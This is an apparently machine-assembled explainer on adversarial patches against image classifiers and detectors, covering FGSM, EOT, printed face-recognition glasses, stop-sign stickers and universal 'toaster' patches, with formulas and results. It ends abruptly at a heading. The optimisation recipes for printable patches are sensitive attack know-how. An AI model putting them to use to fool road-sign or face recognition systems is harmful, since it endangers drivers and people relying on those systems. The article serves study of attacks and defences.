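# Adversarial patches, localised visible noise and Local Gradients Smoothing

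## How image models are attacked, and what a printed attack must survive

An adversarial patch is a small, visible pattern computed to make an image model give a wrong answer. The attacker either pastes it into a digital picture or prints it and places it in front of a camera. A person sees an odd coloured square and still recognises the banana or stop sign next to it, but the model may return a different label. Researchers printed the first attacks of this general kind in 2016, and the name "adversarial patch" dates from 2017. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), a defence from 2018, darkens regions of sharp contrast before the picture reaches the model.

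### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers and returns one label. Inception v3, the network in several of the early patch experiments, accepts pictures 299 pixels wide and 299 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one picture is 268,203 numbers. An image file stores these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the network receives them as fractions between 0 and 1. The network runs them through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and ends with one raw score, or logit, for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for toaster become 84%, 11% and 4%, and the label is "cat".

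During training, a loss function measures how wrong the output is. For a classifier, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so 84% on "cat" gives a loss of 0.17 and 1% would give 4.6. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the loss gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how much the loss rises when that value rises slightly. The procedure that trains the network also produces the loss gradient, with little extra computation.

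The simplest attack takes a single step. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

where x is the picture, y its correct label, L the loss and ε a small step size. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the gradient settles for each pixel whether to raise or lower it, and the method then shifts all of them at once. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label uses the loss for that label and subtracts instead of adding. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times, because the gradient changes as the picture changes.

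Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain why tiny shifts matter. If there are n inputs and their weights have average size w, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε·w·n. The total grows with n even though the shift per pixel stays the same. With w = 0.01 and a shift of one brightness level in 255, each input contributes about 0.00004. All 268,203 inputs together contribute about 10.5, which would be much larger than the scores in the example above.

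### Thin noise and confined noise

That attack spreads its changes over the whole picture and keeps each one below a limit, so that nobody notices. A patch attack drops the limit and restricts the place. The standard way to write it is

$$x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The mask m is a grid of the same size as the picture, holding 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The pattern d holds the patch's own pixel values. Where m is 0, the first term returns the original pixel. Where m is 1, the first term vanishes and d replaces whatever was there: a background pixel of 0.30 under a patch value of 0.95 becomes 0.95, not 1.25. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, the paper that gave "localised visible noise" its name, use this form, although one line of their text prints a minus sign where their objective and algorithm have the plus. Sharma,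 Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give the same equation with p for the mask.

To compute d, the attacker starts with an arbitrary pattern, pastes it into the image, computes the loss gradient inside the mask, takes a small step and repeats. If the pattern has to be a valid image, the attacker also clips every value to between 0 and 1 after each step.

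Four patch sizes recur in the early experiments on 299 by 299 pictures, which have 89,401 pixels in all.

| Side of patch (pixels) | Pixels covered | Share of area | Share of picture width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 14% |
| 52 | 2,704 | 3.0% | 17% |
| 60 | 3,600 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 95 | 9,025 | 10.1% | 32% |

Area makes patches sound smaller than they look. The "10%" patch spans almost a third of the picture's width.

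A patch covering two per cent of the pixels can still have a large effect. Each of the 5,292 colour values in a 42-pixel-square patch can move by 0.5 from mid-grey, for a total change of 2,646. Noise over the whole picture reaches the same total only when it shifts every value by about two and a half levels in 255. In the weighted-sum model, the small, visible patch and the faint, invisible noise therefore have comparable effects. Real networks are not single weighted sums, so this comparison illustrates rough magnitudes and doesn't predict success rates.

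### Two things called a gradient

"Gradient" has a second meaning in this subject, and readers easily mix the two up. The image gradient measures how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, write its strength at a point as

$$\| \nabla x(a,b) \| = \sqrt{(\partial x / \partial a)^2 + (\partial x / \partial b)^2}$$

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. Subtracting neighbouring pixels is enough to estimate it.

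Suppose a toy model's input is a picture of three grey pixels in a row, with values 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The model's loss is 0.4 times the first pixel minus 0.1 times the second, so the third pixel has no effect on it.

- The loss gradient is (0.4, −0.1, 0). Brightening the first pixel raises the loss, and so does darkening the second.
- The image gradient is 0 between the first two pixels and 0.7 between the second and third.

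An attacker would work on the first two pixels, where the picture is perfectly flat. The only sharp edge comes from a pixel that doesn't matter to the model. Repaint the row as 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and the image gradient disappears while the loss gradient stays exactly as it was. (In a deep network it would change somewhat, since there it depends on the picture.)

LGS uses only the image gradient. It relies on the observation that patterns attackers find by following the loss gradient tend to have strong image gradients, though this doesn't follow from the definitions of the two gradients.

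### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack needs one chosen label, say "toaster" for every picture, which is harder.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can perhaps only submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, and researchers study them mainly to test the worst case. A black-box attacker can still compute a patch on their own model and hope it transfers to the target.

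An adaptive attack takes into account the defence as well as the model. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, but patch experiments are often white-box only with respect to the classifier. The experimenter computes the patches with access to all the classifier's weights, then adds a filter that the attacker didn't know about. Such a test provides little evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who knew how it worked.

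The target may also be an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it, whereas a classifier gives the whole picture a single label. Many detectors score a large number of candidate boxes on whether they contain an object. To hide a person, the attacker has to bring the score of every candidate box on that person below the detector's threshold, so a common objective is to minimise the highest of these scores, as Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) do in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. A patch that pushes a classifier towards the label "toaster" does not do this, and Sharma and colleagues report that patches made for classifiers usually fail against detectors.

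### Counting successes

Suppose a classifier labels 760 of 1,000 photographs correctly, a clean accuracy of 76%. An attacker adds a patch to each photograph, and only 76 of the 760 are still labelled correctly. Assuming the 240 that were already wrong stay wrong, accuracy under attack is 7.6%. The attack success rate counts only the 760 photographs the model originally labelled correctly, so it is 684 out of 760, or 90%. If a defence restores enough correct labels to bring the total to 608, accuracy under attack rises to 60.8% and the attack success rate falls to 20%. A good defence raises accuracy under attack and lowers the attack success rate, so a figure such as 90% can't be interpreted without knowing which of the two it measures.

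A reader can't get the attack success rate by subtracting accuracy from 100%, because the two rates may have different denominators. The success rate also depends on the attacker's aim. If only 380 of the 684 wrong labels are "toaster", an attack aimed at "toaster" has a success rate of 50%, while accuracy is still 7.6%. Some authors use a stricter definition, such as Karmon and colleagues, who count a success only when the model gives the target label at least 90% probability. They report separately the looser cases where the target label, or any wrong label, comes first.

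In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) study patches on vehicle roofs as a drone would photograph them. They count only vehicles that the model detects in the clean picture, because a patch cannot be credited with hiding a vehicle the model had already missed. They also repeat each test with an ordinary design of the same size and subtract its success rate, since any large sticker on a roof may interfere with detection. Most published success rates omit this subtraction, so they probably include some cases where the patch worked only by covering part of the object.

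### From the computed pattern to the model's input

Localised visible noise goes straight into the image file and reaches the model almost unchanged. A printed patch has a longer way to go.

A printed attack must first survive the printer, which cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, using one printer and one material, and scanned it. The median colour error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just visible, and the colours were about 46% less vivid on average. Prints also tend to be darker, by an average of 30 levels in 255 according to *We Can Always Catch You* (2021). In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared digital patches with camera images of the printed stickers and found that 99.34% of pixels differed. That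 figure overstates the damage because it counts pixels that are off by a single level. With the same cameras, two shots of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart differed in 78.26% of pixels. The largest change at any pixel separates the two cases better, at about 221 levels for the stickers and 75 for the repeated shots.

Illumination then multiplies the values. Halving the light reduces surface values of 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.2, so the contrast between them halves too. Coloured light scales red, green and blue by different factors. A shadow scales the values in only part of the patch, and a glossy reflection adds white on top of the pattern.

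A patch looks narrower when viewed from an angle. A flat square turned away from the camera by an angle θ appears cos θ times its full width, which is half at 60° and about a third at 70°. Perspective also makes the nearer edge look longer than the far one.

Distance shrinks a patch's image in both width and height. An object of length L at distance d covers fL/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With the simulated drone camera of Shrestha and colleagues (f ≈ 711), a two-metre decal is 71 pixels wide from 20 metres and 24 from 60 metres, so its area in the image falls to about a ninth. If the computed pattern was 256 cells wide, each camera pixel at 60 metres blends a block of roughly 11 by 11 cells. Black and white stripes need at least two camera pixels per pair, so at that distance pairs narrower than about 17 centimetres turn to grey.

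Lens blur has a similar effect at every distance, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, a row that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes exactly 0.5 at every interior pixel. The same blur applied to a broad dark band next to a broad light one only softens the boundary, to 0.25 and 0.75. Because coarse structure survives better than fine detail, attackers often add a penalty on total variation, which is the sum of the image gradient's strength over the whole patch. Bagley and colleagues use it for patches shown to the camera on a flat screen, and *Ti-Patch* (2024) notes that smoother patches also survive compression better. However, a patch smoothed to survive distance has weaker image gradients for LGS to detect.

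The camera's exposure setting multiplies brightness values and clips them at a maximum. At double exposure, values of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1.0, and the difference between them can't be recovered. Automatic exposure depends on the rest of the scene, so the same patch can look different against snow and against a dark wall. The sensor adds random noise and records only one colour at each pixel. As *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) describes, the camera interpolates the two missing colours from nearby pixels, rescales each colour channel to correct for the tint of the light (white balance), and applies a power-law curve to brightness. These steps vary between cameras. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) reports attacks that exploit such differences to fool one type of camera, so success through one camera doesn't guarantee success through another.

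JPEG compression separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at lower resolution. It then splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the strength of each frequency within a block, so weak fine detail becomes zero. Finally, software resizes the frame to the model's input size. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 to 299 pixels wide reduces a 200-pixel-wide patch to 31 pixels and mixes neighbouring colours again.

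An attacker can prepare for much of this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimises the pattern's average effect across many randomly altered copies. How well this works depends on how closely the alterations match real conditions. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, point out that the usual simulation treats the patch as a flat overlay on the picture, so it can show the model a front-facing pattern when a real patch, seen from the same position, would be at an angle, partly out of view or too small to matter.

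## 2016 to 2018: do printed attacks survive changes of angle, distance and light?

Before 2016, researchers who attacked neural image classifiers assumed that the attacker could feed altered pixel values directly to the model. An attacker who works through a camera can't set those values directly. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images, photographed them with a phone, and tested how well the attacks still worked.

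### Photographs of printed noise

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked Inception v3 by adding faint noise to the whole picture, changing each pixel value by at most ε levels out of 255. They computed the noise in three ways. The "fast" method takes one step of the fast gradient sign method. The "basic iterative" method takes many steps of one level each and clips the result to keep the change within ε. The "least-likely class" method also takes many steps, but towards the label the classifier gave the lowest probability, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

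The experimenters used an office printer to print pairs of clean and altered pictures on sheets with QR codes in the corners, then photographed the sheets by hand under normal indoor light. Software then found the QR codes, straightened the photo and cut out each picture at its original size.

To measure the damage, Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate. They took the pictures that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and wrongly after the digital attack, and counted the share that returned to the correct label after printing and photographing. If 50 attacks work digitally and 20 of them fail on paper, the destruction rate is 40%. A high rate is good for the defender. With ε = 16 and 102 randomly chosen pictures per method, they found:

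| Method | Accuracy under attack, digital | Accuracy under attack, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on photographs of the clean prints was between 71% and 80%, so the attacks still lowered accuracy substantially. But the ranking of the methods reversed. The method that almost never failed on digital images was the weakest when printed, and the crudest one lost hardly any of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values.

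A second test supports this. It used only pictures that the digital attack had caused to be mislabelled with at least 80% confidence, which should have favoured the attacker. Accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1% for the fast method, as expected, but rose to 87.5% for the least-likely class method. High confidence on the digital picture was therefore a poor guide to whether the attack would still work once printed.

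They also tested each alteration separately by applying it digitally to 1,000 pictures. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed under 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and under 20% of the least-likely class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% of attacks made with the iterative methods.

The experiment suggested that changes in light were a minor problem and loss of fine detail a major one. But it barely tested angle or distance, because the camera pointed roughly straight at the page and the software used the QR codes to correct most of the remaining tilt and change of size. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, has the same reservation about the range of conditions.

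### Printed glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (October 2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues described the other early printed attack, which targeted face recognition. Noise over a whole face worked every time in digital images, with an average change of only 1.7 levels per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would swamp such small changes. They therefore confined the pattern to the frames of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there change freely instead of keeping the changes faint.

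To make one pattern r work on many photographs of the wearer, they minimised

$$\sum_{x \in X} L(x + r,\, t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

Here X is a set of photographs of the attacker and L is the loss for the person t whom the attacker wants to impersonate. An attacker who only wants to avoid recognition ("dodging") instead maximises the loss for their own identity. At every step the procedure shifted the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, to allow for glasses slipping. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight two penalties that account for printing.

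The first is total variation, which favours coarse structure over fine detail:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A single row of 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1.

The second penalty, the non-printability score, deals with colours outside the printer's range. For one pixel with colour p̂ it is

$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

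where P is a set of colours that the printer can produce. The score for the pattern is the sum over its pixels. Suppose a printer can produce only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A pixel of 0.5 scores 0, because one factor in the product is zero. A pixel of 0.3 scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024, and pure white scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. Sharif and colleagues obtained their set by printing a palette, photographing it and reducing the result to 30 representative colours. They handled inaccurate printing separately, with a table of requested and printed colours. If a request for 0.8 comes out as 0.7, and the pattern needs 0.7, the file sent to the printer says 0.8.

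Three of the researchers wore paper fronts, which cost about 22 cents each, glued to real glasses frames. They tested them against one network trained on 10 people and another trained on 143. Dodging succeeded in 97% to 100% of images in five of six tests. In the sixth, it failed on every image with the original frames but succeeded in 80% with larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. Impersonation succeeded in 88% to 100% of images in four of six tests and in about 16% in the other two. When the system accepted only high-confidence matches, one impersonation success rate fell from 88% to 48%.

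A cautious reader might trust the impersonation figures more than the dodging figures. When Sharif and colleagues tried randomly coloured glasses on a commercial face recogniser, dodging worked immediately for several images, so some of the dodging may come from covering part of the face with anything bright. Random colours are far less likely to make the recogniser mistake the wearer for a chosen person. The conditions also favoured the attacker, since the wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly.

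### The sceptical case

As a car approaches a road sign, its distance and angle to the sign constantly change. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes were enough to defeat the printed attacks of the time.

They photographed stop signs from a car and computed attacks on 100 cropped signs against YOLO, a widely used object detector. They used the fast and iterative methods and L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that searches for a small effective change. For the first two, they allowed pixel values to shift by up to 51 levels out of 255, far more than usual, so that weak noise could not explain a failure. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

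| Pattern on the printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

The iterative pattern more than halved the detection rate at half a metre but made almost no difference at one and a half metres. The result at the longer distance is weaker than it looks, because YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs there, leaving only about 28 signs to calculate the destruction rates from.

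Lu and colleagues also found an exception when they computed attacks on 30 further signs against a traffic-sign classifier and tested the prints in the same way. For the fast method, the destruction rate fell with distance, from 70% to 22%. By the same arithmetic, the second figure is based on about nine signs. Still, they plausibly attribute the fall to these patterns being coarser, and so easier to see from further away. Distance destroys fine patterns but not every pattern, and any one pattern tends to work best at a particular distance.

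Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running on a windscreen camera. YOLO rarely misidentified an altered sign. In one run it reported a sports ball for two frames and a stop sign in the rest. In a small laboratory test of viewing angle, YOLO recognised an altered sign at distances from 20 centimetres to two metres, except from one angle at about 20 centimetres, where it consistently reported a toilet.

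From this they concluded that the attacks work only in carefully chosen positions. They reasoned that a car taking a majority vote over successive frames would still recognise the sign, so "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances". They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

Each of their three attacks optimised the pattern for a single picture, at one size and from one angle, and none was designed to work across many views. The attack on YOLO was also clumsy, as they acknowledge, because it pushed all of the detector's outputs towards zero, including the box coordinates, when only the stop-sign score mattered. The experiment is good evidence that attacks designed for one view fail in others, but we can learn little from it about attacks designed for many views.

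### Optimising for many views at once

OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) replied within about a week, accepting the observation but disputing the conclusion. An ordinary attack that made a classifier label a picture of a cat "desktop computer" did fail under image transformations, even at a zoom of 1.002. But when OpenAI optimised the picture over many random rescalings, a single altered version fooled the classifier at all the desired scales. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the optimisation made the attack work under those changes too.

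*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea into Expectation over Transformation (EOT). In a toy example of why it works, an attacker can change the three cells of a pattern by d₁, d₂ and d₃, each between −1 and 1. The wrong label wins if its score rises by more than 3. The score rises by 3d₁ + 2d₂ − d₃ when the pattern is seen from the front, and by 3d₁ − d₂ + 2d₃ when it is seen from the side.

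| Pattern (d₁, d₂, d₃) | Rise from the front | Rise from the side |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1), tuned to the front | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1), tuned to the average | 4 | 4 |

The first pattern is the best possible from the front but does not work from the side. The average of the two formulas is 3d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.5d₃, so an attacker who follows its gradient raises all three cells. The resulting pattern is weaker from the front than the first, but it clears the threshold from both viewpoints.

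The full objective of Athalye and colleagues is

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, \| LAB(t(x')) - LAB(t(x)) \|_2\right]$$

The original is x, the altered version is x′ and the target label is y\*. T is a chosen distribution of transformations, and 𝔼 is the average over it. Each t drawn from T might rotate, shrink and darken the picture. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label after the transformation. The second penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space where equal distances look like roughly equal differences in colour. The constant λ balances the two terms.

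The attacker cannot compute that average exactly, so they estimate it by sampling. At each step, the procedure draws a set of random transformations, applies them to the current pattern, runs the classifier on the results and backpropagates the loss through the transformations to the pattern. It then averages the resulting gradients, uses them to change the pattern slightly and clips the pixel values to the valid range.

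The logarithm also helps to spread success across views. A pattern with a target probability of 0.99 from one viewpoint and 0.01 from another has the same average probability, 0.5, as a pattern that scores 0.5 from both. But the average logarithm is −2.3 for the first pattern and −0.7 for the second, so the objective strongly favours the second.

### From flat pictures to objects

For a solid object, x is the texture, the colour pattern wrapped round the shape, and t has to produce a picture of the object in some pose. The gradient has to pass through this rendering step. Athalye and colleagues noticed that once the pose, lighting and other settings are fixed, each pixel on the screen is a weighted mix of texture pixels plus a constant. The whole rendering is then

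$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

where the matrix M holds the weights and b supplies the background. The gradient for the texture is the gradient for the screen multiplied by the transpose of M, meaning that each screen pixel passes its gradient back to the texture cells it shows, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose a texture has three cells. In one pose, the first screen pixel mixes the first two cells equally and the second screen pixel shows only background. If the gradient on the screen is (0.6, −0.4), the gradient on the texture is (0.3, 0.3, 0). The third cell's gradient is zero because it is on the far side of the object, so the attacker needs other poses to decide its colour. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at a time. They reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next because calculating M and b for a new pose takes a lot of computation.

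An attack that has to survive a wider range of transformations generally needs to change the original more. In the toy example, an attack that only has to work from the front needs changes of just over 0.5 per cell, since 6 × 0.5 = 3. An attack that has to work from both viewpoints needs just over 0.75, since no pattern can raise both scores by more than four times the size of its changes. Each new viewpoint adds a condition, and cells that help in one view may hurt in another. At the extreme, no attack can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

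This trade-off only partly applies to an adversarial patch, because its pixel values are unrestricted. The universal printed patch of 2017 was trained with Expectation over Transformation (EOT) so that it would keep working as viewing conditions changed.

### What EOT achieved

Athalye and colleagues first tested flat digital pictures. They altered 1,000 photographs, each to be classified as a randomly chosen target label, and tested each altered picture under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average, Inception v3 returned the target label in 96.4% of cases and the correct one in 0.9%. It classified the unaltered pictures correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations.

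They then simulated ten objects, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, and altered each one for 20 different target labels. Over 100 random poses of each of the 200 altered objects, the classifier output the target label in 83.4% of cases on average. The standard deviation was 21.7 points, and the attack worked much less often on some objects.

Finally, they 3D-printed two objects, a turtle with the target label "rifle" and a baseball with the target label "espresso". The simulation for these also varied camera noise, lighting and the printer's colour errors. They photographed each object 100 times while walking round it and moving it up and down.

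| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close in meaning to the target label, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

This answered the objection about angle well, because careful camera alignment can't explain the turtle result. It answered the objection about distance less well. The simulated camera moved only between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, a change of 20%, and the flat pictures varied in scale by a factor of about 1.6, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the camera distance between their two sets of photographs. EOT can include a wider range of distances, but these experiments didn't show what the drawbacks would be.

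### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, took on the road signs themselves. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, minimises

$$\lambda \| M_x \cdot \delta \|_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

Here δ is the pattern, and the mask M_x confines it to the stickers. J is the loss for the target label and f is the classifier. The first term keeps the change small, and NPS is the non-printability score from the work on glasses. The last term averages over views, as in EOT, but the views xᵢ include real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles as well as synthetic variations. Tᵢ moves the stickers with the sign, so they tilt when the sign is tilted in a photograph.

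To find good places for stickers, they first computed a pattern that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes gathered where the classifier was most sensitive. They put the stickers there and recomputed the colours.

Photographs capture effects that a simulation may miss. But, as Athalye and colleagues object, the attacker has to take and prepare many photographs for each sign, and the approach has no obvious extension to solid objects.

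The experimenters attacked two small classifiers, one trained mostly on American signs and one mostly on German signs. In the laboratory, they photographed a stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. Black and white stickers in the style of abstract art made the American classifier misclassify the sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. Stickers shaped like graffiti did so from 10. Abstract art stickers made the German classifier misclassify the sign as "Speed Limit 80" from 12.

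These tests covered distance much better than the turtle tests did, with an eightfold range. But they included steep angles only at short distances. All five angles, up to 60 degrees, were tested at 5 feet, and every photograph taken from beyond 20 feet was head-on. Some attacks also succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

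In the drive-by test, a phone on a moving car filmed the sign, starting about 250 feet away and going no faster than 20 miles an hour, and every tenth frame was classified. The art stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of frames with the American classifier and 87.5% with the German one. A poster covering the whole sign with a fainter pattern produced it in 100% of frames with the American classifier. Clean signs were classified correctly in every frame.

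However, the experimenters had cut the sign out of each frame by hand. When they later used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the American classifier output the target label in 70% of cases and the German one in 60%. The rates for any wrong label, including the target, were 90% and 100%.

### Do the stickers fool a detector?

The next objection centred on the cropping. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another standard detector, on the images and videos of the altered signs for their paper *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published pictures. In the videos, they found altered signs about as well as real ones, although they had more trouble with small, distant signs. Lu and colleagues give no detection rates and say the effects are too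 strong to need significance testing.

They offered several reasons why a classifier with hand-made crops is a poor stand-in for a detector:

- Cropping removes most of the change in distance. A sign 40 pixels wide and a sign 400 pixels wide both end up filling the same 32 by 32 input, and differ mainly in sharpness. Stretching the crop to a square also removes much of the slant.
- A small input may be easier to attack, because fewer pixels have to change. Each prediction in the version of YOLO they describe draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many.
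- Detectors place their boxes inaccurately. A usual standard counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A box of the right size can be off by a third of its width and still pass, so a pattern has to work at many positions inside the box.
- A detector can use the surroundings of the sign, which the crop throws away.

They also argued, more theoretically, that if one pattern works across a range of distances and two viewing angles, the network's mistakes must vary in an orderly way with the viewing geometry, even though nobody trained it to make mistakes. They found this puzzling and thought it simpler to suppose that cropping had removed the effects of distance and angle. That explanation doesn't cover the turtle, since no crop can undo the rotation of a solid object and bring its far side into view.

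The October experiment was a limited test of detectors because it used stickers that Eykholt and colleagues had computed against classifiers. It showed only that the attack didn't transfer. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, but they didn't claim that detectors were immune.

Eykholt's group responded in December with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which describes stickers computed against YOLOv2 itself. In the video, YOLOv2 detected the stop sign only when the camera was close to it, probably too late for a car to brake safely. The same stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames, although the group hadn't used that model to compute them.

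Numbers followed in July 2018. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports how often YOLOv2 missed an altered stop sign in video:

| Setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two rectangular stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 202 of 236 frames (85.6%) | 210 of 247 frames (85.0%) |
| Outdoors | 156 of 215 frames (72.5%) | 146 of 230 frames (63.5%) |

These rates are the share of all frames in which YOLO missed the sign. They include any frames in which it would have missed a clean sign too, which the earlier A4 tests suggest can happen often when a sign is small in the picture. So the attack's true effect may be smaller than 63.5% to 85.6%. The drop outdoors also fits the sceptics' view that uncontrolled conditions weaken attacks, though this attack still worked there.

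Lu and colleagues were right that attacks computed for one view break down in others, and that success against a classifier on neatly cropped images proves little about a detector. But by the end of 2018, their broader hope that changing viewpoints would make such attacks a minor problem no longer had much support. Attackers had shown that one printed pattern can work across many views of an object, and that stickers computed against a known detector can hide a real sign in most frames of a video. The evidence was much weaker for detectors whose internals the attackers didn't know, and for steep angles at long range. The majority-vote argument also remained partly open, because knowing the share of missed frames isn't enough to determine whether a car would recognise the sign in time to stop.

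## 2017 to 2018: the printable patch and localised visible noise

The attacks on road signs and 3D-printed objects altered the object the model had to recognise. The attacker needed access to the stop sign, or had to manufacture the turtle, and computed each pattern for one object. In December 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google published *Adversarial Patch*, in which the attacker puts a sticker next to the unaltered object. The sticker makes a classifier return a label of the attacker's choice, such as "toaster", for almost any scene. Because the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance, one person could compute the pattern and others could download and print it.

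### One patch for any picture

Brown and colleagues describe the pasting step as a function A(p, x, l, t), which they call the patch application operator. It takes a patch p, a picture x, a position l and a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. It transforms the patch, moves it to the position and replaces the pixels underneath. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* writes the operator out with a mask, which amounts to the standard patch formula with a mask that moves with the patch:

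$$x' = (1 - m_{l,t}) * x + m_{l,t} * p_{l,t}$$

The subscripts mean that the position and the transformation apply to the patch and its mask together, but not to the picture. For example, if a row has five pixels, each with the value 0.3, placing a two-cell patch of 0.9 and 0.1 at the second pixel gives 0.3, 0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3. Rotating the patch by 180 degrees first gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3.

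The attacker then looks for the patch that does best on average over many random draws, by maximising

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P\big(y^* \mid A(p, x_i, l_i, t_i)\big)$$

where y\* is the target label, N is the number of draws, and each draw i picks a training picture xᵢ, a position lᵢ and a transformation tᵢ at random. This is a variant of EOT that also averages over pictures and has no penalty for visible change.

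Averaging over many pictures during training makes the patch universal. Suppose a green edge on the patch raises the "toaster" score by 2 when the background is grass and lowers it by 1 when the background is a room. If a quarter of the training pictures show grass and the rest show rooms, the average effect is −0.25, so training removes the green edge. Only features that help against most backgrounds remain. Brown and colleagues point out that earlier universal attacks had to change every pixel and included no physical tests.

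Attackers still use the same approach against newer models. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) computes universal patches against CLIP models, which match pictures with written descriptions. The optimisation chooses both the mask and the pattern, and penalises the mask's total area to keep the patch small.

### Five networks and a toaster

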